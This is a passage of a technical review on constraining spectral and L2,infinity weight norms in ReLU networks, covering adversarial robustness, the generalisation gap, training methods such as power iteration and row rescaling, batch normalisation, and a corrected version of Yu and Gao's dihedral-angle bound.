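# Constraining weight-matrix norms in ReLU networks: effects on adversarial robustness and the generalisation gap

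## What are these matrix norms, and why might constraining them help?

A norm constraint caps the size of each of a neural network's weight matrices throughout training. Researchers have tried such constraints to make classifiers harder to fool with tiny changes to the input, and to narrow the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data. A matrix's size can be measured in several ways. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The L2,∞ norm is the length of the matrix's longest row. The two are equal for some matrices, but for an n×n matrix they can differ by a factor of √n, and much of the theory depends on that factor.

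### The network and two ways it can fail

A ReLU network takes in a vector $x_0$ (for an image, the list of its pixel intensities) and passes it through L layers. Layer $l$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_l$, adds a bias vector $b_l$, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero:

$$x_l = \max(0,\; W_l x_{l-1} + b_l).$$

The function max(0, z) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each row of $W_l$ holds the incoming weights of one unit, and n is the number of units in a hidden layer. Because every step is either affine or a ReLU, the network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces.

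In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make an otherwise accurate network of this general kind mislabel it. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%, so accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

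Robust accuracy measures the second of these. The tester fixes an attack radius ε, runs an attack that searches within distance ε of each test input for a change that raises the loss, and reports the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Farnia, Zhang and Tse point out in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) that finding the worst possible change is generally intractable, so robust accuracy can overestimate robustness, and a better attack could lower it. Certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, because it counts only inputs for which someone has proved that no change within ε alters the label.

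The other failure is that a network can fit its training data closely but do worse on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error on new data and its error on the training data. The robust gap is the same difference measured under attack, and it tends to be much larger. Farnia and colleagues start from earlier findings that adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has perturbed) produces networks that resist attacks on training images far better than attacks on new ones.

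### Two ways to measure a matrix

The spectral norm of W is

$$\|W\|_2 = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Wx\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where the vector norms are ordinary Euclidean lengths. A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. Linear algebra textbooks call that number the largest singular value.

The L2,∞ norm needs no search over directions:

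$$\|W\|_{2,\infty} = \max_i \|w_i\|_2, \quad \text{where } w_i \text{ is row } i \text{ of } W.$$

The L2,∞ norm also measures stretching, but at a single output. Entry $i$ of $Wx$ is the inner product of row $i$ with $x$. For a unit vector $x$, that product is at most the length of the row, with equality when $x$ points along the row. So for unit inputs, the L2,∞ norm is the largest value that any single output can take, while the spectral norm is the largest length that the whole output vector can have.

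The spectral norm and the L2,∞ norm of an n×n matrix can differ by a factor of √n. For the identity matrix, both norms are 1, because it leaves every vector unchanged and each of its rows has length 1. If every row is instead the same unit vector $u$, the L2,∞ norm is still 1, because the longest row has length 1. But when the input is $u$, every output equals 1, so the output vector has length √n. No unit input gives a longer output, so the spectral norm is √n. For a layer with 784 units, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, √n is 28.

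These two matrices are the extreme cases of a general inequality, for which *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry with applications to high-dimensional statistics* (2017) gives a short proof:

$$\|W\|_{2,\infty} \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{number of rows}}\;\cdot\|W\|_{2,\infty}.$$

The left half holds because no single entry of a vector exceeds the vector's length. For the right half, take an input $x$ of length 1. The squared length of $Wx$ is the sum of the squares of its n entries, one for each row of $W$. No entry is larger than the length of the longest row, so the length of $Wx$ is at most √n times the length of that row. Where a matrix falls between these bounds depends on how closely its rows align, because a single input can maximise every entry of $Wx$ at once if the rows are parallel but not if they are perpendicular.

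A limit on the spectral norm is therefore stricter than the same limit on the row norms. If the spectral norm is below β, every row norm is also below β, whereas keeping every row norm below c guarantees only that the spectral norm is below c√n.

The problem gets worse when layers are stacked, which amounts to multiplying their matrices. The spectral norm of a product never exceeds the product of the spectral norms, but the L2,∞ norm can break this rule. For example, the longest row of the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has length √2, but the matrix's square contains the row (1, 2), whose length of √5 exceeds √2 × √2 = 2. The L2,∞ norm of AB is instead at most the L2,∞ norm of A times the *spectral* norm of B. If the rows of two n×n matrices have length at most c, the rows of their product can therefore reach length c²√n, and each further hidden layer can add another factor of √n.

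### Why smaller might be better

The first hope is that a network with small norms will give outputs that change little when its inputs change. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all pairs of inputs (the global constant) or over inputs near one point (the local constant). When a layer's input changes by $r$, the bias cancels, and the quantity before the ReLU changes by $Wr$, whose length is at most $\|W\|_2\|r\|_2$. The ReLU never enlarges differences, so a whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) treats this bound as the basic result of the field. If each of the $L$ layers has spectral norm at most $\beta$, the product is at most $\beta^L$.

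Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned this into a statement about attacks. Write Λ for the network's Lipschitz constant and λ for that of the loss function, which for the usual logarithmic loss is at most √2. Then

$$\text{expected loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{expected ordinary loss} + \lambda\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon.$$

If Λ is small, an attacker with radius ε can change the network's output only slightly. Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11 for its eight weight layers. Their product is roughly 790,000. That is an upper bound, and a real perturbation would have to line up with the most-stretched direction of every layer in turn to reach it. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound allows for adversarial examples but does not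 show that they exist, though a small bound rules them out.

A small Lipschitz constant helps only if it is small compared with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by a thousand divides the Lipschitz constant and every margin by a thousand, but the network still assigns the same label to every input, including adversarial examples. A norm limit helps only because of how training works. The usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the easiest way for an optimiser to increase the margin is often to enlarge the weights. Under a limit, it has to increase the margin by finding better directions for the weights.

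The second hope is that constraining the norms will reduce overfitting. Suppose that two training images lie a distance d apart and carry different labels, perhaps because someone mislabelled one of them. A function that gives one of them a score of +1 and the other −1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/d, so closer pairs require steeper functions. Limiting steepness therefore rules out many of the functions that would memorise such errors, which should leave the network fewer ways to fit noise.

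Learning theory measures the richness of a class of functions by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well functions in the class can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs. Luo and colleagues describe the generalisation gap as scaling with this complexity, which in turn scales with the largest Lipschitz constant in the class. But the underlying theorems give only upper bounds, so shrinking the constant lowers the bound and may not reduce the gap itself, which may already have been far below it. A bound that Cisse and colleagues quote for this purpose also contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for images it suggests lowering the constant but gives no usable figure. The link to robustness is similarly tentative. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still describes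 robustness as something that researchers expect of networks with small constants.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and colleagues identified the problem and also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Surprisingly, the benefit they had in mind was lower error on ordinary new data. They gave no algorithm for the penalty and did not test it experimentally.

Limits on row length have a separate origin. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) reduced overfitting by switching off randomly chosen units during training while also capping the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector. This cap, which work on dropout calls a max-norm constraint, is the same as the L2,∞ constraint. It was not then intended as a defence against attackers.

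Parseval networks were the first serious attempt to use spectral norms for robustness. Cisse and colleagues kept the rows of each weight matrix close to unit length and close to perpendicular, which holds the spectral norm near 1. They argued that limiting row length alone does not control the spectral norm. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) used the spectral norm to stabilise the training of image generators. Each generator is paired with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and such pairs are notoriously unstable. They divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm, so that the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1. Later the same year, Farnia and colleagues applied the method to adversarial training to reduce the robust gap.

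In *Improve the Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with $L_{2,\infty}$ Normalization*, Yu and Gao (2020; journal version 2023) return to a row-based norm. They limit the $L_{2,\infty}$ norm of every weight matrix to at most $c$ and leave the biases unconstrained. They argue that this makes the network's graph bend less sharply where its flat pieces meet. They also use the limit to derive a guarantee against small perturbations and a bound on Rademacher complexity.

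This appears to be the constraint that Cisse and colleagues had dismissed as too weak. Both positions are defensible, because a row limit does bound the spectral norm, but the bound is c√n, which can be large. In one of their experiments, Yu and Gao use hidden layers of 784 units with c between 0.2 and 0.5, so the row limit by itself allows each hidden layer to stretch its input by a factor of up to 5.6 at the lowest c and 14 at the highest. For the row limit to guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1, c would have to be about 0.036.

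### Weight decay, batch normalisation and weight normalisation

Several common techniques also act on the scale of a network and are easy to confuse with a norm constraint.

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the loss. This penalises large weights but doesn't cap them as a norm constraint does, so an optimiser will still increase them if the fit improves enough. The penalty also doesn't measure how far a matrix can stretch a vector, which is what matters here. The squared entries sum to n both in the n × n identity matrix and in a matrix of n identical unit rows, so both receive the same penalty, although the second can stretch a vector √n times as far as the first. Szegedy and colleagues tried weight decay on single-layer MNIST classifiers. Raising its strength from 0.0001 to 1 roughly doubled the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero, from 0.062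 to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Yoshida and Miyato penalised the spectral norm itself in 2017. Miyato and colleagues carefully distinguish that penalty from their own method, which sets the norm to a chosen value.

Batch normalisation rescales activations, the numbers flowing through the network, using their mean and spread over a batch of training examples. It does not limit the weights, and it can undo the effect of a limit on them. Where the spread is small, dividing by it makes the layer steeper, so a network with batch normalisation may have a large Lipschitz constant even if its weight matrices are small.

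Weight normalisation, which Salimans and Kingma introduced in 2016, is the method closest to the row constraint, but its name is confusing because it doesn't limit the length of a row. It rewrites each row as a direction multiplied by a length and trains the two separately, which changes the path that training takes. Miyato and colleagues analyse a version that fixes every row length at 1 and find a different drawback. The squared singular values of such a matrix must add up to the number of rows, so the matrix can stretch an input most when one singular value accounts for the whole sum. Its rows are then all parallel, and the layer responds to only one feature of its input. A discriminator benefits from being sensitive to its input, so training tends to push it towards this case. A spectral limit avoids this trade-off between sensitivity and the number of features used, because every singular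 value can equal the limit at once. The same geometry applies to the L2,∞ constraint, under which a layer can also stretch its input most when its rows are parallel.

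## How is a norm constraint imposed during training?

Each step of ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, then moves every weight a short distance against it. Nothing in that step keeps the weights small. Most ways of imposing a norm constraint add a correction after each step that shrinks any matrix whose norm exceeds the limit.

### Rescaling long rows

Yu and Gao use about the simplest correction there is. In each iteration, they do the following for every layer:

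1. Take a gradient step on the weight matrix, $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W \text{Loss}$, where η is the step size.
2. Take the same kind of step on the bias vector.
3. Compute the Euclidean length of each row $w_i$ of $W$. If it exceeds c, replace the row with $c\,w_i / \|w_i\|_2$. Otherwise leave the row alone.

A rescaled row keeps its direction, so the unit still responds to the same input pattern, but less strongly. The biases don't need a limit because they cancel when two inputs are compared.

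The limit holds exactly after every iteration, and the result is the matrix closest to $W$ that satisfies it, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Yu and Gao give no timings, but the extra computation should be slight, because measuring the rows takes one pass over the weights, while the gradient step uses every weight at least once for each example in the batch. They warn that training may never converge if c is very small, so they stop when accuracy on a held-out validation set starts to fall.

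### Dividing by the spectral norm

The spectral norm takes more work, because it depends on how all the rows act together. An exact calculation for a large matrix is too slow to repeat at every step. Farnia and colleagues follow Miyato and colleagues in estimating it by power iteration, which starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats two updates:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|_2}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W^T v}{\|W^T v\|_2}.$$

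The estimate is $\sigma(W) \approx v^T W u$. Each round multiplies the part of $u$ that lies along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most-stretched direction soon dominates. Starting from scratch can take many rounds. But a single gradient step barely changes $W$, so Farnia and colleagues keep the $u$ from the previous step and run only one round per update. They then apply the rule

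$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max(1,\; \sigma(W)/\beta)}.$$

If the norm is already below β, the divisor is 1 and the matrix stays the same. Otherwise, the division scales the whole matrix down until its norm is β. Miyato and colleagues always set the norm to the chosen value, even when this enlarges the matrix. Farnia and colleagues found that the looser rule, which only caps the norm, made classifiers train faster.

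Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm, because $v^T W u$ never exceeds it for unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The true norm after the division may therefore be slightly above β. If the finished network needs a guarantee, it is worth running more rounds at the end.

### Both methods on a 2×2 matrix

Take a limit of 1 for both norms and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

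Its rows have lengths 5 and 1. Yu and Gao's rule divides the top row by 5 and leaves the bottom row alone.

To estimate the spectral norm, we start power iteration at $u = (1, 0)$. Then $Wu = (3, 0)$, which normalises to $v = (1, 0)$. The product $W^T v = (3, 4)$ has length 5, which is the first estimate, and normalises to $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A second round gives 5.064, correct to three decimal places. Farnia and colleagues' rule then divides all four entries of $W$ by 5.064.

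The table also includes singular-value clipping, which lowers every singular value above the limit to the limit and leaves the others alone.

| Method | Top row | Bottom row | Row lengths | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 5, 1 | 5.064, 0.592 |
| Row rescaling, c = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1.342, 0.447 |
| Spectral normalisation, β = 1 | (0.592, 0.790) | (0, 0.197) | 0.987, 0.197 | 1, 0.117 |
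| Clipping at 1 | (0.654, 0.745) | (−0.381, 0.472) | 0.992, 0.606 | 1, 0.592 |

Row rescaling leaves a spectral norm of 1.342 because the two unit-length rows point in similar directions. Spectral normalisation meets the stricter limit, but it shrinks the bottom row to a fifth of its length even though that row was not too long. Clipping meets the limit while changing the matrix less. It is the spectral counterpart of Yu and Gao's rule because it gives the nearest matrix within the limit, but it needs all the large singular values rather than just an estimate of the largest.

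### Why convolutions need care

A convolutional layer slides a small set of filters across an image and computes the same weighted sums at every position. This operation is linear, so a matrix $W$ can represent it. For a 32×32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, $W$ has about 4.3 billion entries, although the 3×3 filters that generate it contain only 36,864 weights.

A convolutional layer's norm can be larger than the norm of the matrix made by reshaping its filters (together called the kernel) into one row per filter. Miyato and colleagues normalised this smaller matrix, which describes the layer's effect on one patch of the image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a change to one pixel enters the output several times. For example, a one-dimensional filter with three weights of 1/√3 has norm 1 as a 1×3 matrix, but when it slides along a long constant signal, every output is √3 times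 the input. In two dimensions, a k×k kernel that moves one pixel at a time can have a true norm up to k times that of the reshaped matrix. The factor depends on how the layer pads the image's edges and on the stride, since a longer stride reduces the overlap.

Farnia and colleagues measured the size of the error on a version of AlexNet with two convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the shortcut, the kernels had norms of exactly 1.60, as intended, but the layers' true norms were 7.72 and 7.45. Together, the two layers could stretch a change by a factor of up to about 57, instead of the intended limit of 2.56. The network fitted its training data perfectly but generalised worse than one whose true norms were 1.60.

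They avoid building the giant matrix $W$ by running power iteration on the convolution itself. The vector $u$ takes the shape of the layer's input. Applying the convolution to $u$ replaces multiplication by $W$, and applying the transposed convolution, which deep-learning libraries already provide, replaces multiplication by $W^T$. Both use the layer's own stride and padding.

Row lengths don't have this problem, because each row of the giant matrix contains the weights of one filter and zeros elsewhere. The longest row is therefore as long as the longest filter (rows at the image's edge may lose a few weights), so rescaling long filters would impose the L2,∞ constraint on a convolutional layer exactly. Yu and Gao analyse only fully connected networks, and they list whether the constraint would help convolutional ones as an open question.

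### The cost in training time

Farnia and colleagues timed 40 passes through the training data on one graphics processor, with and without spectral normalisation. In the table, adversarial training means training on batches perturbed by a 15-step projected gradient attack.

| Network and data | Training | Without (s) | With (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 229 | 283 | 1.24 |
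| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 2,917 | 3,077 | 1.05 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 315 | 547 | 1.73 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 2,994 | 3,300 | 1.10 |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | ordinary | 17 | 31 | 1.84 |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | adversarial | 67 | 89 | 1.32 |

Normalisation adds a much smaller proportion of time to adversarial training because the attack takes up most of the training time. Power iteration runs once per weight update, however many steps the attack takes. Three adversarial runs with the Inception architecture took about 61% of the baseline time with normalisation. This can hardly be a real saving, since normalisation only adds work, and is probably due to something about the machine or the baseline runs. The correct convolutional method took between 2% less and 11% more time than the kernel shortcut.

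### Penalties, clipping and orthogonal weights

One can also add a penalty to the loss instead of enforcing a limit. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the spectral norm amounts to subtracting a small multiple of $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$ from $W$ at each step, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the corresponding singular vectors. This shrinks only the direction that $W$ stretches most, so it is gentler than dividing the whole matrix. But like other penalties, it doesn't guarantee that the norm stays below any particular limit.

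Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared seven methods, including weight decay, this penalty and spectral normalisation. They also tried a "spectral hammer", which resets the largest singular value to the limit after each step. The norm still drifted above its target, because several singular values can grow in one step and the method resets only one.

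Clipping avoids this, but computing every singular value at every step takes a lot of computation. In 2018, Sedghi, Gupta and Long found an efficient way to compute them all for convolutional layers, though Farnia and colleagues object that it works only for a stride of 1 and one kind of padding. Newhouse and colleagues avoid computing the singular values by applying a polynomial with only odd powers to the weight matrix, which reshapes them all at once using only matrix multiplication. This works because $WW^TW$ has the same singular vectors as $W$ and the cubes of its singular values. Their "soft cap" applies $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$ to each singular value $x$. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. In their tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, spectral normalisation and two forms of capping kept the norm at or below its target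 and came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay.

Orthogonality methods go further and push every singular value towards 1, including the small ones. Some add a penalty on the difference between $W^TW$ and the identity matrix. Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks use an update that maps each singular value $x$ to $(1+s)x - s x^3$, where $s$ sets how strong the pull is. With $s = ½$, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98 over three updates. Miyato and colleagues object to this because a layer may need to respond strongly to some features of its input and weakly to others.

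Reparametrisation makes the constraint impossible to break. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix, and a formula converts it into an orthogonal one before the network uses it. Luo and colleagues describe several such formulas. For example, $B = W - W^T$ is skew-symmetric for any square $W$, meaning that $B^T = -B$, and the Cayley transform

$$\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)^{-1}$$

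is then always orthogonal. It requires a matrix inverse, and it can't produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. The matrix exponential of $B$ is also orthogonal. Björck's iteration instead approaches the nearest orthogonal matrix in repeated steps, and its simplest version is the Parseval polynomial with s = ½.

### Limits that come from the optimiser

Since 2025 a good deal of work has moved the constraint into the optimiser. Most of it builds on Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon accumulates gradients into a matrix, as other optimisers do, and then sets all of that matrix's singular values to approximately 1. The result, $U$, has a spectral norm of about 1 however large the gradient was. Combined with weight decay of strength λ, the update is

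$$W \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)W - \eta U = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W + \eta\lambda\left(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}U\right).$$

In the form on the right, the new $W$ is a weighted average of the old $W$ and a matrix of spectral norm 1/λ, so if the old norm was at most 1/λ, the new one is too. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out this reading, crediting Sfyraki and Wang, and identifies the update with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for optimising within a bounded set. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) also shows that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves a problem with a spectral-norm constraint. The optimiser AdamW offers no such guarantee, because its updates have no fixed spectral norm.

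At the usual settings, though, the limit is far too loose to constrain the norms. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used λ = 0.0005, which sets the limit at about 2,000, or 2,200 after allowing for approximation error in $U$. They trained three image classifiers with each of three optimisers, and the largest layer norms stayed between about 1 and 55. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such limit, often gave smaller norms than Muon. A limit of 1 would require λ = 1, which is 2,000 times the decay they used. Muon adds little training time: 100 passes of adversarial training on a large network took 52 hours 29 minutes, against 51 hours 47 minutes with gradient descent.

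Several 2026 methods hold the norm at a chosen value instead. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) rescales each matrix to a fixed spectral norm, again using power iteration. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) avoids rescaling by choosing updates that don't affect the direction the matrix stretches most. The largest singular value then stays the same, provided the step is too small for the second largest to overtake it. OrthMuon, from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), keeps the rows of a matrix perpendicular and of length 1, so both its L2,∞ norm and its spectral norm are 1. It ran at 98% of Muon's speed on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. These methods were designed to improve language-model training rather than adversarial robustness, but they suggest that even strict constraints need not be slow at scale.

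### How batch normalisation can undo the constraint

Batch normalisation can cancel the effect of a weight constraint because it divides each unit's values by their spread over the batch. Halving a unit's row of weights halves both the values and the spread, so the output of the batch normalisation stays the same, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If batch normalisation follows a layer, neither Yu and Gao's row rescaling nor dividing the whole matrix by its spectral norm immediately changes the network's function, so the network stays as steep as before even though the weights satisfy the constraint.

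One remedy is to leave out batch normalisation, as Farnia and colleagues did in their main experiments. Another is to count it as part of the layer by multiplying its scaling factors into $W$ before measuring the norm of $W$. This is possible because batch normalisation normally uses stored averages after training, so it multiplies each unit's value by a fixed number.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the problem can get exponentially worse with depth. For any number of layers m, there are orthogonal weight matrices, each with a spectral norm of 1, for which the network with batch normalisation has a Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{am}$, where C and a are positive constants. Without batch normalisation, the product bound would keep the constant at or below 1. The main proof covers networks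 without activation functions, and an appendix extends it to ReLU.

The proof compares two inputs, each a matrix whose rows are the examples in a batch. One has linearly dependent columns, and the other differs from it by an exponentially small amount that breaks the dependence. Multiplying by a weight matrix and rescaling columns cannot remove a linear dependence, so the first input's columns stay dependent through every layer. With suitably chosen weights, the same operations gradually spread the second input's columns apart, until the two outputs are a fixed distance from each other. A classifier applied to those outputs can have a substantial margin and still change its prediction after an exponentially small perturbation of the input.

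This is a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues built such networks, the distance between the specially constructed pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs even the 95th percentile of the stretching barely changed with depth. That is only partly reassuring, because attackers search for bad cases. A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the normalisation is recomputed from each perturbed batch. A deployed classifier with stored averages applies a fixed rescaling instead, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms measured with that rescaling included.

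## How does a row-norm constraint change the shape of a ReLU network's function?

Limiting the row norms of a ReLU network keeps the flat pieces of its function from meeting at sharp angles. Yu and Gao prove a lower bound on those angles and argue that gentler bends make the function smoother and so reduce overfitting. The bound holds once an algebra error is corrected, but it gives little information about wide networks with several layers. The claim about overfitting is much weaker, because many gentle bends can add up to a steep surface.

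### A surface made of flat faces

If a ReLU network has one input and a single output, such as the score for one class, its graph is a line made of straight segments. With two inputs the graph is a surface like a faceted roof, and higher dimensions work the same way. Each flat face lies above a linear region, a part of the input space in which no ReLU unit switches on or off. There the network computes $F(x) = g \cdot x + b$, where the gradient $g$ lists the slope in each input direction. The gradient is different in the next region, so the surface has a crease along the boundary. The dihedral angle is the angle between the two faces at that crease. It is 180 degrees when there is no bend and gets smaller as the fold gets sharper.

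In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) enumerated every region of some small trained networks. Those with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average, and each region had an average of 9.8 neighbours. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights in any fully connected ReLU network, the average number of neighbours is at most twice the number of inputs, which is 10 for these networks.

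Yu and Gao prove in their Lemma 3.4 that exactly one unit switches at each crease. Two units can switch along the same stretch of boundary only if the equations for where they switch are multiples of each other, which has probability zero when weights are drawn at random. To extend this result to trained weights, Yu and Gao assume that those weights are random values near a minimum of the loss.

A unit can also switch without making a crease. If every unit in the layer above is off, for example, the switch has no effect on the output. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) therefore allows one linear region to contain several activation patterns. Creases in deep networks can also bend. A first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane, but a later unit's crease changes direction where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer, as Rolnick and Kording (2019) show in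 *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*.

### The sharpest bend with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} l_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + d.$$

When unit $i$ switches on, the gradient changes from $g$ to $g + l_i w_i$. The length of this gradient jump is $\delta = |l_i|\,\|w_i\|_2$. The constraint limits the length of $w_i$ to $c$. The output weights $l_1, \dots, l_m$ form a single row, whose length is also at most $c$, so $|l_i| \le c$. Therefore $\delta \le c^2$.

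To turn the jump into an angle, note that a face with gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the vector $(g, -1)$. The surface turns at the crease by the angle between $(g, -1)$ and $(g + l_i w_i, -1)$. These vectors end at two points a distance δ apart, on a plane that lies at distance 1 from the origin. Seen from the origin, a segment of length δ on that plane looks longest when it is straight ahead, with its midpoint at the nearest point of the plane. Each half then spans an angle of arctan(δ/2), so

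$$\text{dihedral angle} \;\ge\; 180^\circ - 2\arctan(\delta/2).$$

A jump of δ in slope turns the surface most at a valley or ridge whose sides have slopes of −δ/2 and δ/2. The same jump turns the surface less where it is steep. For example, going from a slope of 0 to 1 turns it by 45 degrees, but going from 10 to 11 turns it by about half a degree.

With c = 0.3, the jump is at most 0.09 and the faces meet at an angle of at least 174.8 degrees. A classifier's decision depends on the difference between two scores. That difference can bend twice as much, because subtracting one output row from another can give a row of length 2c, so the minimum angle falls to about 169.7 degrees.

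### How depth loosens the bound

In a deeper network, suppose the switching unit is in layer k. No other unit switches as the input crosses the crease, so the layers below layer k act as one matrix, and so do the layers above it. The gradient jump is again a number times a vector. The vector describes how the unit responds to the network's input, and the number describes how the output responds to the unit.

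Each further matrix in a product can increase the row norm by a factor of up to c√n. The vector therefore has length at most $c(c\sqrt n)^{k-1}$, and the number is at most $c(c\sqrt n)^{L-k-1}$. Multiplying them gives

$$\delta \;\le\; c^L\, n^{(L-2)/2},$$

whichever layer contains the unit. For c = 0.3 and width 784, the factor c√n is 8.4. A network with three weight layers can then have a jump of 0.756, which guarantees an angle of about 139 degrees. A fourth layer raises the limit to about 6.4 and lowers the guaranteed angle to 35 degrees.

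If the hidden layers have different widths, the limit on a unit's jump is $c^L$ times the product of the square roots of all the hidden widths except its own layer's, so units in the narrowest layer can make the sharpest bends. Yu and Gao's CIFAR-10 network has hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units. With c = 0.5, a unit in the second layer can make a jump of up to 0.125 × √2048, or about 5.7. The angle is guaranteed only to be at least about 39 degrees, which would permit a very sharp fold.

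A spectral-norm limit avoids this dependence on width. If every layer has spectral norm at most β, the same argument gives $\delta \le \beta^L$. For β = 1, faces meet at 127 degrees or more at any width and depth.

### A slip in Yu and Gao's bound

The preprint's Lemma 3.5, for one hidden layer, and Theorem 3.1, for deeper networks, give different formulas from those above. Each states two expressions, one for each case in the proof, and the weaker of them is the guarantee. For a jump limit of δ, it is

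$$180^\circ - \arccos\frac{4-\delta}{4+\delta}, \quad\text{where the correct bound is}\quad 180^\circ - \arccos\frac{4-\delta^2}{4+\delta^2}.$$

The second expression is the arctangent bound in another form. The error is in the proof of Lemma 3.5, where Yu and Gao bound $\|l_i w_i\|_2^2$ by $c^2$. Both $l_i$ and $w_i$ can have size $c$, so the correct bound is $c^4$. This error also affects Theorem 3.1.

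If δ is below 1, its square is smaller still, so the stated bound is true but weaker than it could be. Above 1, the stated bound is too optimistic. Both situations occur among the settings that Yu and Gao used in their experiments:

| Network | c | Largest jump δ | Correct bound | Preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any width | 0.3 | 0.09 | 174.8° | 162.9° |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 784 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 167.2° | 153.4° |
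| same | 0.3 | 0.756 | 138.6° | 133.0° |
| same | 0.4 | 1.792 | 96.3° | 112.4° |
| same | 0.5 | 3.5 | 59.5° | 93.8° |
| CIFAR-10, hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 | 0.5 | 5.66 | 38.9° | 80.1° |

(Theorem 3.1 assumes equal widths, so the last row uses the larger of the two.)

A network with two hidden units is enough to break the stated bound. Take c = 2 and

$$F(x) = \sqrt3\,\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 2x+2).$$

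The output row (√3, −1) and each row of the first layer have length 2. At x = 0 the slope changes from −2 to about 1.46, and the two segments meet at about 61 degrees, which is below the 90-degree minimum given in Lemma 3.5.

Yu and Gao also offer a tighter bound, Corollary 3.1, for when the layers below the switching unit together act as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The corollary needs the multiple to be at most 1, because a larger multiple makes every slope steeper and can sharpen the crease. Yu and Gao reason that such a matrix does not change the angle, which is true of a rotation but not of every multiple of one.

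None of this undermines the qualitative claim that a smaller c forces larger angles. Yu and Gao still say in the abstract of their 2023 journal version that the constraint leads to large dihedral angles, and therefore to smoother functions and less overfitting.

### Gentle bends can add up to a steep surface

Yu and Gao suggest that an overfitted network has too many local fluctuations, so a smoother one should overfit less. This reasoning is intuitive, and they do not prove that the angles are related to error on new data. There are also several reasons to doubt that the angles are the right thing to look at.

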